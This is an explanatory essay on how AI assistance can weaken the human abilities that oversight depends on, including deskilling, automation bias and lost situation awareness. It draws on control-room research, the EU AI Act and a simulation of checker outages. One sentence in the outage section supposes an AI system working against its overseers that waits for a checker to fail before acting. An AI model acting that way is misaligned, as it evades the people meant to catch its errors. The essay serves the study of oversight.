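# Human abilities that oversight depends on, and how AI assistance can weaken them while output improves

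## Oversight roles, assisted output and unaided ability

Human oversight of AI means giving a person the job of checking what an AI system produces or does, and the power to correct, stop or overrule it. The overseer is whoever does that job, usually alongside other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. Hospitals, public offices, software companies and AI laboratories rely on human oversight, and some laws require it.

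A doctor, for instance, examines a patient's bowel through a camera while a detection aid marks possible growths on the screen. He decides whether each mark is a real growth and must also spot any growths the aid misses. A benefits official handles claims with a program that scores every file and recommends payment, refusal or further inquiry, and the decision goes out under her name. An engineer gives a programming job to an AI agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out many steps on its own. The agent edits files, runs tests and sometimes pauses until the engineer approves its next action or the finished code.

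Human overseers are a safeguard only to the extent that they would notice something wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that including a reviewer in a process diagram does not show that she would notice a problem. A good record of work done with an AI tool does not show this either. Years of working with a good tool may weaken the abilities an overseer needs, or keep a newcomer from acquiring them, while the work they produce with the tool keeps improving.

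### What an overseer has to be able to do

Independent judgement is the ability to reach a reasoned view of a case without taking it from the tool. The benefits official exercises it when she reads the income statements and dates in a file and reaches a decision she could defend even if the program had given no score. One bias that Mitchell and colleagues list as hindering overseers is anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

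Verification is the narrower ability to tell correct work from faulty work using evidence other than the tool's own claims. The engineer may be unable to write the agent's code in the time available but still see that the tests, which all pass, never run the function that changed. Reading the agent's summary of its own work does not count as verification, because the agent that may have made a mistake also wrote the summary. Evidence can also lack independence in less obvious ways. Gan and Gan describe a reviewer and a second AI model who both rely on the same incorrect reference document, so their agreement is no further evidence that the work is correct.

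Overseers may also have to carry on without the tool. Detection aids crash, suppliers withdraw products, and some cases lie outside anything the tool's makers tested. Somebody then has to finish the examination or decide the claim. A person's unaided ability is how well they do the task without the tool. An organisation's fallback is the people and procedures it relies on in these situations. Conditions during a failure may be worse than on a normal day without the tool. Gan and Gan note that if a checker stops working because the work has drifted beyond its coverage, the human reviewers will receive unfamiliar cases.

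Two further things support these abilities. The first is situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing now and what is likely to happen next. An engineer who knows the programming language perfectly but has not followed the agent's last forty steps is badly placed to judge whether the next one is sensible. The second is the persistence to examine the two-hundredth approval request as closely as the first, and the willingness to refuse it when refusing causes delay or annoys a manager. These depend more on character and working conditions than on skill. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when users click through prompt after prompt and stop paying attention to what they are approving. They also argue that overseers must want to do the job well and must work where doing it well brings some reward, which a daily target for files closed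 does not provide.

### Where the concern comes from

The concern is older than modern AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The paper starts from a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the operator's work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when something abnormal happens. But automation has removed the routine work that kept the operator able to handle abnormal events.

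She argues that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around its target. Physical skill deteriorates without use, especially the fine points of timing, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. When he takes over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so he needs more skill than usual. If the readings look odd, he will find it hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own clumsy correction.

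Knowledge also depends on use. People more easily recall what they use often, and they develop a working understanding of a plant only through use and feedback. Bainbridge observed that former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and that knowledge goes out of date within hours. Manual operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic controller has no time to do this.

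Even monitoring is difficult for the operator. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person can keep up effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge argues that confirming that the computer's decisions are correct is harder still. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and on more information than a person can, so the operator cannot follow them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. This argument is weaker where checking the work is much easier than doing it, as it is for a claim paid twice to the same household.

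The paper draws on earlier studies and observation of industrial plants, not a new experiment, and its details are specific to control rooms with dials and alarms. Its remedies differ by problem. To keep their skills, operators should take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. A manual response is feasible if the process can run safely for several minutes while somebody works out what is happening, but failures that come within seconds need an automatic response. This part of the discussion ends with the observation that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene.

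### Four failures that look alike

Suppose the benefits official approves a claim she should have refused. The record contains the wrong decision and her name. The mistake could have happened in at least four different ways.

She may have lost the ability to catch this kind of error through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. She may never have formed the skill, because she joined the office after the program arrived and it did the work that would have taught her. She may have the ability but not have used it, because the program raised no warning or because she went along with its recommendation to pay, which is automation bias. Or she may know the rules and be ready to disagree but have lost track of the current situation, because the program merged two household records on Tuesday and nobody has told her as she looks at the result on Thursday.

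Much of the vocabulary for lost and unformed skills comes from medicine, where failure to form a skill is usually called "never-skilling". In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) argue that never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling. An experienced doctor's decline can be measured against earlier assessments, but a skill that never formed leaves no drop in the record, and examinations that presuppose the skill may not test for it. Tsim and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees, so for that group it remains a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism. Never-skilling is not always harmful. Surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard never learned to do certain operations without it, and they do not need to. An unformed skill matters if someone is relying on it, as an organisation does when it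 names its staff as the fallback.

Medical writers add a further category, mis-skilling, in which a person learns faulty reasoning from a tool's errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the three terms together. Mis-skilling is an especially awkward failure to form a skill for an overseer, because she will be confident in the wrong method.

Automation bias, in the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, is the use of an automated cue as a substitute for looking for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes this definition in a discussion of hiring software. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation. For example, a doctor might prescribe an unsafe dose because the software gave no warning (omission),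 or drop a suitable drug because of a false alert (commission). Experts are susceptible too. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link the related problem of complacency to conditions in which other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A refresher course in benefits law would therefore do little for an official whose problem is automation bias, since she already knows the law.

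The tests have to differ for the same reason. To detect deskilling, an examiner gives the official new cases to handle without the program and compares her scores with her earlier ones. A newcomer has no earlier scores, so the examiner has to compare her with a required standard or with colleagues who trained without the program. This test cannot detect automation bias, because with the program off the official has nothing to defer to and may do very well. To detect that bias, the examiner has to plant errors in the program's output while it is running. Both kinds of test can miss a loss of situation awareness if every case arrives as a complete file, away from live work. To detect that loss, the examiner has to interrupt live work and ask the official what the system has done so far and what it will do next.

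| Failure | What is missing | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Practice | Regular work without the tool |
| Failure to form a skill | Initial learning | Teaching and supervised practice before, or alongside, use of the tool |
| Automation bias | Use of an ability that is there | Recording one's own view before seeing the tool's; fewer, better-chosen approvals |
| Losing track of the situation | Current information | Time for handover, better displays, a more active part in the work |

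In practice, deskilling and automation bias overlap. Tsim and colleagues describe deskilling as the accumulated result of many acts of deference, each of them reasonable and even efficient at the time. Deskilling also leads to more deference, since someone who can no longer check a recommendation has little choice but to follow it. An examiner who finds an official accepting a program's bad advice should therefore establish what the official can do without the program before attributing the error to automation bias.

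### Why good results with the tool do not settle the matter

Suppose a benefits office plants 100 errors in a batch of claims. An official working alone catches 70 of them, and with a new checking program she catches 95 on a comparable batch. When the office repeats the exercise some years later, she catches 96 with the program but only 40 alone.

If the office tests people only with the program, it will see the score rise from 95 to 96, which is a small but real improvement on ordinary days. But when the program is down, she will miss 60 errors in 100, up from 30.

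Both can be true because the program has improved by enough to cover her decline. Assume that she never dismisses an error the program flags, and that the share of her missed errors it catches doesn't depend on how many she misses. At the start she misses 30 errors alone and 5 with the program, so it catches 25 of the 30, or five in six. Later she misses 60 alone and 4 with the program, so it catches 56 of the 60, or fourteen in fifteen. If she still caught 70 on her own, she would now catch 98 with the program.

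The figure of 96 also fits a happier story. Suppose the program had not changed and still caught five in six of the errors she missed, while she had learned from its warnings and now caught 76 alone. It would then pick up 20 of the remaining 24, and the total would again be 96. Nothing in the assisted figure distinguishes the official who has improved from the one who has lost almost half her ability. Assisted output, the quality of what person and tool produce together, is one quantity and unaided ability is another. Measuring the first says nothing about the second. (Even a proper unaided test has to count false alarms as well as misses, or an official who rejected every claim would get full marks.)

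Psychologists have long drawn a closely related distinction between performance and learning. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge observable during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later retention and use in new settings. Each can occur without the other. In a classic maze experiment, rats that went unrewarded for ten days made as many errors as rats that never received a reward. When food appeared on day 11, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there all along, so they had been learning the maze even though their performance had not shown it. The converse happens in training, where practising one thing repeatedly in a single block usually produces quick gains in the session, but spreading the practice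 out usually produces better retention. Soderstrom and Bjork add that learners tend to judge how much they have learned by their performance during practice, and may come to prefer the less effective method.

The gap can be even wider with an AI tool because, unlike the rats' performance in the maze, a person's assisted performance is partly the tool's work.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes a person's immediate output (Y), such as the code produced or the problem answered, from the change in their unassisted ability (ΔK = K₁ − K₀). K₀ is what the person can do unassisted before a period of AI use, and K₁ is what they can do unassisted afterwards, including after a delay and on new kinds of problem. The usage records that AI companies publish cover millions of conversations and contain information about tasks and outputs (Y), but not about K₀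 or K₁. Controlled experiments can measure ΔK, but with at most about a thousand participants, most of them students or novices. Fan thinks much of the apparent disagreement about AI and skills comes from using one kind of evidence to answer questions that the other kind addresses.

None of this establishes that unaided ability falls. Fan claims only that existing measurements cannot show whether AI has eroded skills across the population. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that people had the same fear about pocket calculators, yet reviews of classroom studies found that pupils' skills improved. They suggest that generative AI might turn out differently because a calculator takes over only the arithmetic, while a language model can also take over composing the thought. They treat this as a hypothesis with early and limited support.

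## Which abilities an overseer needs, and why

Whether a fall in unaided ability matters depends on what oversight requires of the overseer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and propose four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably. An overseer has causal power if she can change the system's behaviour or its consequences. She has epistemic access if she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. She has self-control if she can decide on that action and carry it through, and fitting intentions if she wants to do so.

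On this account, an overseer is effective only if she meets all four conditions to a degree that suits the job. Causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so Sterz and colleagues describe an effective overseer as a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

### The ability behind each condition

Causal power can depend on the overseer's own skill as well as on equipment and permissions. Someone working beside a factory robot needs a stop button that works, and an admissions officer needs permission to disregard a ranking. But an overseer may have to do more than stop a system. A benefits official who can no longer work out an award herself can cancel the program's wrong recommendation but can't replace it with the right one.

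*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things an overseer might achieve, ranked from least to most demanding. In a handover, she takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, which requires situation awareness. In error detection, she identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, so that she and the system may do better together than either would separately. The ranking does not fit every job, because a handover can demand more than error detection. An official who takes over during a breakdown has to do the whole task, while noticing that one household appears twice in a payment run takes very little skill.

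Most of the abilities at issue fall under epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues say includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what each possible intervention would lead to, and which of those results is best. This covers situation awareness, verification and independent judgement. In their account, the overseer needs only enough knowledge to reduce the risk in question.

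Self-control depends less on skill. One example is a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Knowing more traffic law would not help the overseer stay focused, though training might help them notice sooner that their attention has drifted.

An overseer's intentions can be malicious, as when a racist overseer of a university admissions system marks down applicants of colour. More often, the design of the job undermines good intentions. A personnel manager who must both hire the strongest candidates and correct the software's unfairness may find that these duties conflict. Sterz and colleagues also point out that accountability can backfire. If an overseer has to file a report after every override and expects to have no good explanation, she may let a doubtful output stand. Lost skill would make this worse, because an overseer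 who can no longer work through a case has less to put in the report.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the four conditions. They regard it as something that makes a person more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and self-control, and to use her causal power well. That is reasonable for a definition of effective oversight at a given moment. But an official who satisfies the definition today could fail it in five years, even with the same authority, screen and good intentions. Whether she still satisfies it will depend largely on her competence.

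### Who has to understand the system

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) address a similar problem that arises in the debate about autonomous weapons. They argue that a person can be part of the process without controlling it, since his whole task might be to press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

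A system satisfies tracking if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. It would have acted differently if those reasons, or the morally important facts, had been different. One example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. It gave good results but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

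Good results would not have exposed this fault. Someone had to think of a case with snow but no wolf, or a wolf but no snow, and had to know what distinguishes a wolf. Similarly, a benefits program might refuse claims with no telephone number because past fraudulent claims often lacked one. An official who knows only the program's past accuracy has no grounds to object, but one who understands why the rules deny benefits to some people will see that a missing number is not a reason to refuse a claim.

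Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the aim is to have people along the chain who are "capable and motivated" to prevent harm, not merely to find someone to blame after an accident. They doubt that a formal duty produces such people. A commander deploying an autonomous weapon would have to assess, among other things, how well it complies with the laws of war in that setting, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether his staff could switch it off at once. Official procedures may require these assessments even if no one is able to make them.

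Tracing requires only one suitable person, who might be a designer, so why does the benefits official need any special ability? Her office could rely on a specialist or a second automated checker, or suspend doubtful decisions until someone has investigated them. Gaube and colleagues favour distributing oversight this way. In their scheme, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient's scan, while a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many scans.

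This means that no one person needs every ability, but the substitutes have limits. A designer who studies weeks of results can prevent future mistakes, but too late for a patient whose bleed the software missed this morning. A second checker needs its own evidence. Suspending a decision is safe only when waiting does little harm, and a family without rent money cannot wait long. Each arrangement also needs someone who can tell whether it is working.

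### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties. Article 14, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market, to supply each system in a way that lets its overseers do certain things. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The table lists these provisions with the abilities they presuppose and the conditions to which Sterz and colleagues match them.

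| Provision | Ability it presupposes | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a): understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Situation awareness; verification | Epistemic access |
| 14(4)(b): remain aware of automation bias | Noticing that one has stopped checking | Epistemic access; self-control |
| 14(4)(c): interpret the output correctly | Knowing what a score or flag does and does not mean | Epistemic access |
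| 14(4)(d): disregard, override or reverse the output | Independent judgement; willingness to refuse | Causal power; self-control |
| 14(4)(e): intervene in the system or stop it | Recognising in time that something is wrong | Causal power; self-control |
| 26(2): competence, training, authority and support | All of the above | Epistemic access; causal power |

Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the law, because it regulates what people do, not what they want. Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14 covers understanding a system's output but not its input, although a wrong income figure can make a sound program produce a wrong award. The provision on automation bias calls for awareness of the tendency, which is a weaker requirement than resisting it.

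The Act originally set most of these duties to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

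A larger omission, which Gan and Gan observe, is that the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they could manage while an automated component is unavailable. Mitchell and colleagues make a related complaint that governance frameworks in general list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision. One could read the duty in Article 26 as continuing, so that a deployer breaches it when an overseer's competence lapses. But a deployer who never tests the overseer without the AI would have no way of knowing about the lapse. Unlike the Act, the rules for airline pilots and reactor operators require recent practice.

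### Oversight that exists only on paper

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on risk scores in American courts and child protection. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that research supports none of the three approaches.

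An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Giving that employee discretion over the algorithm's output does not make her good at judging it. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode their risk assessment tools, usually to detain defendants whom the tools recommended releasing. Green counts this as harmful, although it is harder to establish whether a particular detention was a mistake than whether a facial recognition match was wrong. None of the policies defines meaningful oversight, and studies had found that explaining an algorithm's output can lead people to trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong.

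Green's second criticism is that such policies legitimise flawed systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score has no use if it is not allowed to change sentences, and if it does change them, it needs a better defence than the judge's freedom to ignore it. Oversight also gives organisations someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the vendors who had put the system into use blamed the investigators' poor work.

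The evidence on overseers is less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. He himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes, and Sterz and colleagues read the wider literature as mixed. Much of the evidence also concerns numerical predictions and predates today's language models. But even if some overseers succeed, the charge of legitimising flawed systems still holds if governments accept a named overseer as a safeguard without checking that she is one.

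Green also applies Bainbridge's point about control rooms to public offices, where staff have to correct an algorithm that predicts better than they do. The gap may be wide. Margondai and colleagues write that specialists with doctorates scored 65% on a set of graduate-level science questions in late 2023, when the best AI model scored 39%, and that models overtook the specialists within roughly a year. In some medical trials, AI alone has also done better than the doctor. If the tool makes better decisions than the official, her declining skill might seem not to matter.

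But an overseer can be useful without outperforming the tool. Suppose a program decides 4 claims in 100 wrongly, and an official working alone would get 10 wrong. If she corrects three of the program's four mistakes and changes nothing else, one error remains. If she also overturns five correct decisions, there are six errors, two more than the program made without her. Her usefulness depends on how well she can tell the program's wrong decisions from its right ones, and someone who would decide most claims correctly by herself may still be poor at this.

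Where overseers cannot make that distinction, their approval adds nothing, and pretending that it does is harmful. Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before they use it. This is sensible, but it still depends on human skill. Someone has to establish that the program is more accurate, using cases whose right answers are known independently, and notice when new kinds of claim have made that finding out of date.

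### Knowing what to want

Making a program more accurate also does not settle what it should be accurate about. This suggests that machines could do the checking while people decide what to aim for. Dividing the work this way is attractive if skill at checking fades without practice but judgement about aims does not.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work on meaningful control in distinguishing proximal reasons, such as a reason to brake now, from distal reasons, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can brake and merge faultlessly without following the plan. The paper's main example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse to protect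 what she cares about. The paper proposes that she set rules, values and limits beforehand, and specify when the agent must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards, she would inspect what it did and revise her instructions.

Some of an overseer's judgement would probably survive without practice. A benefits official who has not opened a file for five years still wants families in need to be paid and fraudulent claims to be refused. These general commitments do not seem to depend on repetition the way the timing of a manual skill does.

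The head of the research group knows that she values confidentiality, but she learned how to apply that value by answering questions herself and finding out which harmless-looking ones touch on unpublished work. If the agent answers them all, she will have fewer occasions to discover where her rules are wrong. To revise the agent's instructions, she also has to recognise when a reply was a mistake, which is a form of verification. Baum and colleagues list failures of inspection among the ways their scheme can fail. They also point out that a human assistant absorbs an employer's aims through training and conversation, but an employer cannot rely on an AI agent to do so. The head of the group therefore has to spell out more of what she wants than she would for a person.

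Some evidence suggests that tools can also alter people's aims. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and sentencing. Risk scores led them to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, and people may make this shift without realising it. The cases were simulated and participants could see the score, so the experiments do not show that values decay through disuse or stay changed once the tool is gone. But they do count against assuming that tools leave judgement about aims untouched. It is plausible that people keep their broad values while their checking skill erodes, but the claim that they also keep the judgement needed to apply those values to a case is weak.

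### Institutions and societies

The same argument applies to organisations. According to an essay in Social Europe, a court or a ministry consists largely of human judgement accumulated over decades. Its staff know which precedent governs an unusual case and which line in a budget hides a real problem. Much of this is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot fully state, and some of it belongs to a group of colleagues more than to any one of them.

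The essay describes how such knowledge could disappear. A tool saves time, as in a British government trial in which 20,000 civil servants each saved about 26 minutes a day. Managers then find that fewer people can produce the same output, and they first cut the junior posts, where people learn judgement from their seniors. Steady output hides the loss, as the official's assisted scores did. The savings appear in this year's budget, but nobody is responsible for whether the office could work without the tool in five years. The essay adds that the AI Act assesses systems one at a time and so misses the combined effect of dozens of ordinary ones.

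The trial figure measures only time saved, so the claim that this will lead to a shortage of senior officials is a prediction. Institutions can also preserve judgement in ways that individuals can't, such as through written precedents, appeals and recruitment. But the size of their staff is a poor guide to whether they have succeeded. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025 and the number of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who reconcile conflicting reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9%, so each had about 14 papers to handle instead of about 12.

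Still, an institution can lose some skills without harm. Few people now believe that literacy made human thought poorer, though Plato, as Margondai and colleagues recall, condemned writing for what it would do to memory. An office that no longer knows how to run a typing pool can decide claims as well as before. Even when an ability is valuable, people may not need to keep doing the work that used to produce it. Gan and Gan argue that simulations and specially designed exercises may replace routine production in keeping people able to verify. They cite medical education, where deliberate practice on simulators has outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. The benefits official need not calculate awards by hand if she has another way to keep her ability to recognise a wrong one.

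*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the concern to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to take part in them, as workers and taxpayers, for instance. If AI gradually replaces that participation, people could lose influence over these systems without any sudden seizure of power. A government that raised its revenue mainly from automated industry, for example, would have less reason to fear a strike. Losing influence over one system could also hasten its loss in the others.

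This argument is mainly about leverage. A population could keep every skill discussed here and still find that its institutions no longer needed its cooperation. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, it would have lost causal power while keeping epistemic access. Losing skills could speed up the process, because fewer people would notice that an institution had stopped serving them and fewer could run an alternative. The argument is conceptual and depends heavily on whether voters and governments would act to protect their influence while they still had it.

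### When an ability is critical

These objections narrow the concern but do not eliminate it. An ability still seems critical if it catches errors that matter, no other person or system would catch them in time, and people could not rebuild the ability before they needed it.

Gan and Gan observe that training begun in response to a problem cannot protect decisions made before the training takes effect. An organisation should therefore compare how long a skill takes to recover with how long its decisions can wait. If a skill takes a month to recover, it is safe to let it lapse only if the work can stop for at least that long.

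The doctor's ability to see growths that the detection aid fails to mark passes the test easily. If he misses one too, the patient may not be examined again for years, and he cannot learn to see such growths in a week. The official's ability to spot a claim paid twice does not pass, provided that a nightly comparison of records finds duplicates and the office can recover the money. Her ability to recognise a wrongful refusal is harder to classify. An appeal tribunal may correct the mistake, but only after a family has gone months without the money. Her skill is less critical if the office makes emergency payments while an appeal is pending.

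Which abilities are critical for the engineer depends on how the company releases software. Remembering the name of a library function is not critical at any company. Recognising that an agent's change exposes customers' data is critical at a company that publishes code within minutes and has the AI model that wrote it also review it. That ability is less critical at a company that can hold the release for a week and bring in an outside specialist.

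The test can mislead when each organisation applies it alone. Each of ten hospitals might let a skill lapse because it could call on the other nine, and this would look safe to each hospital until all ten needed help in the same week. Organisations that share a tool, and so could lose it on the same day, need to apply the test together. They also need to decide how much of a critical ability to keep. For example, they could set a detection floor, which is the minimum share of errors that their people must be able to catch when the tool is unavailable.

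## Models of how better tools can leave weaker overseers

An organisation that sets no detection floor can let its overseers' skill decline without anyone being careless. Gan and Gan show this in a mathematical model of an organisation whose staff check work with an automated checker. The managers know that skill fades without practice, and they bear the full harm from every error that gets through. They choose the mix of practice and training that minimises the combined cost of errors and skill upkeep. When a better checker becomes available, their best choice is to maintain less skill, so their staff do worse when the checker fails.

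Gan and Gan simulated these results using settings they chose for illustration, not ones estimated from a real workplace. The results therefore show how a decline could happen, but not how common or how large it is.

### Measuring detection

The model uses signal detection theory, a standard way of measuring how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. An official looking for faulty claims can flag a faulty one, which is a hit, or flag a sound one, which is a false alarm. The sensitivity index, d′, takes account of both rates:

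d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half of the curve lies below the centre, and z(5%) is −1.645 because 5% of the curve lies below that point. An official who flags faulty and sound claims at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is.

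One of the simulated organisations detects 50.0% of errors when its checker is down, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, so its d′ is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. With the checker running, it detects 91.1% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Since z(91.1%) is about 1.348, its d′ rises to 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993.

Squaring these d′ values makes the checker's contribution easier to see, because d′² adds up across independent sources of evidence. Gan and Gan treat each source as a noisy reading of whether a case contains an error. Averaging four independent and equally noisy readings halves the noise, which doubles d′ and quadruples d′². This organisation's d′² is 2.71 without the checker and 8.96 with it, so the checker contributes 6.25. Of the remaining 2.71, people with no training in the task would account for 0.25, and the staff's trained skill accounts for 2.46.

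The total is smaller if the sources overlap, as they do when the official and the program rely on the same incorrect record. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) say that the value of an AI recommendation depends partly on what it adds to the information a person already has. Their model also allows for people who combine the recommendation with their own information imperfectly.

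### Why a better checker makes skill worth less

Suppose the staff in this example gain one more unit of skill, measured in d′². When the checker is down, their detection rate rises from 50% to 61%. When it is running, the rate rises from 91.1% to about 93.5%. With a much better checker, one that contributed 16 units instead of 6.25, the rate would rise only from 99.6% to 99.7%, because few errors would be left to catch. Each unit of skill costs the same to train in all three cases, so managers with a better checker stop paying for the last units.

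However, the checker and staff skill can make each other more valuable when an organisation tolerates so few false alarms that staff with weak evidence flag almost nothing. Better evidence of any kind then brings many more cases close to the threshold for flagging, so a little extra skill leads staff to flag more of them. In the model, this happens only if the permitted false-alarm rate is below 2.28% and staff detect fewer than half of the errors. With a 1% limit, it happens when staff detect between 3.9% and 28.5% of errors. It cannot happen if untrained people using the checker already catch half of the errors.

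The argument also assumes that people's skill adds something while the checker is working. If skill mattered only during outages, a better checker would not by itself make it less valuable. Some tools may also help only experts. For example, a program that flags odd patterns in a claimant's income may be useful only to an official who knows which patterns have innocent explanations, so improving it could give the office a reason to train her more.

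### What the simulated organisations do

Gan and Gan compare three organisations that are identical except for their checkers. Each loses 15% of its trained skill every period and can replace it by keeping some routine work away from the automation for staff to practise on, or by running separate training. Outages take up a fifth of all periods and last about eight periods on average, because an outage has an 88% chance of continuing into the next period. A working period has a 3% chance of being followed by an outage.

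The table shows the simulated results after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time. All detection rates assume a 5% false-alarm rate.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution to d′² | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Trained skill, in units of d′² | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
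| Errors detected at the start of an outage | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After 5 periods of outage | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| After 10 periods of outage | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

Replacing the weakest checker with the best raises detection on ordinary days from 86.8% to 99.3% but lowers it at the start of an outage from 75.0% to 21.5%. People with no training in the task would detect 12.6%, only about 9 points less than staff who had the best checker. These staff start regaining skill as soon as the outage begins, and after ten periods they are only 6 points behind staff who had the weakest checker.

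The organisation with the weakest checker loses about 0.77 units of skill each period. It replaces 0.50 of this through practice, using all of its routine work, and 0.27 through training. The organisation with the best checker has so little skill to maintain that 0.07 units of training are enough. Practice disappears before training because Gan and Gan assume that the first units of training cost much less than practice does. The order could change if the costs were different, so the simulation is not evidence that workplaces will give up practice first.

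The managers' choice is reasonable if judged by the overall miss rate. Over a long history of working periods and outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During outages, however, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. Since outages fill a fifth of the time, they account for about 8.3 of the first organisation's 8.8 percentage points.

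This trade is good only if errors are no more common during outages than at other times, which the simulation assumes. A faulty software update could disable a checker and also introduce the errors it would have caught. An attacker, or an AI system working against its overseers, could also wait for an outage to act. Staff would then miss 78.5% of errors, so the 8.8% average would be no protection.

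The risk depends on how long outages last as well as on the supplier's uptime figure. Gan and Gan compare lasting outages with outages that occur independently in each period, keeping the checker unavailable 20% of the time in both cases. With independent outages, the benefit of a first unit of skill is 2.46, in the model's units of cost, whether or not the checker is working. With lasting outages, the benefit is 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. When outages last, managers therefore have the most reason to train people after the checker fails, which is too late to help with the first decisions made without it.

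Organisations have even less reason to train if others bear the harm from their errors. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of that harm keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and at the start of an outage it detects 23% of errors instead of 50%. A benefits office is arguably in this position, since a family bears most of the harm when the office wrongly refuses its claim.

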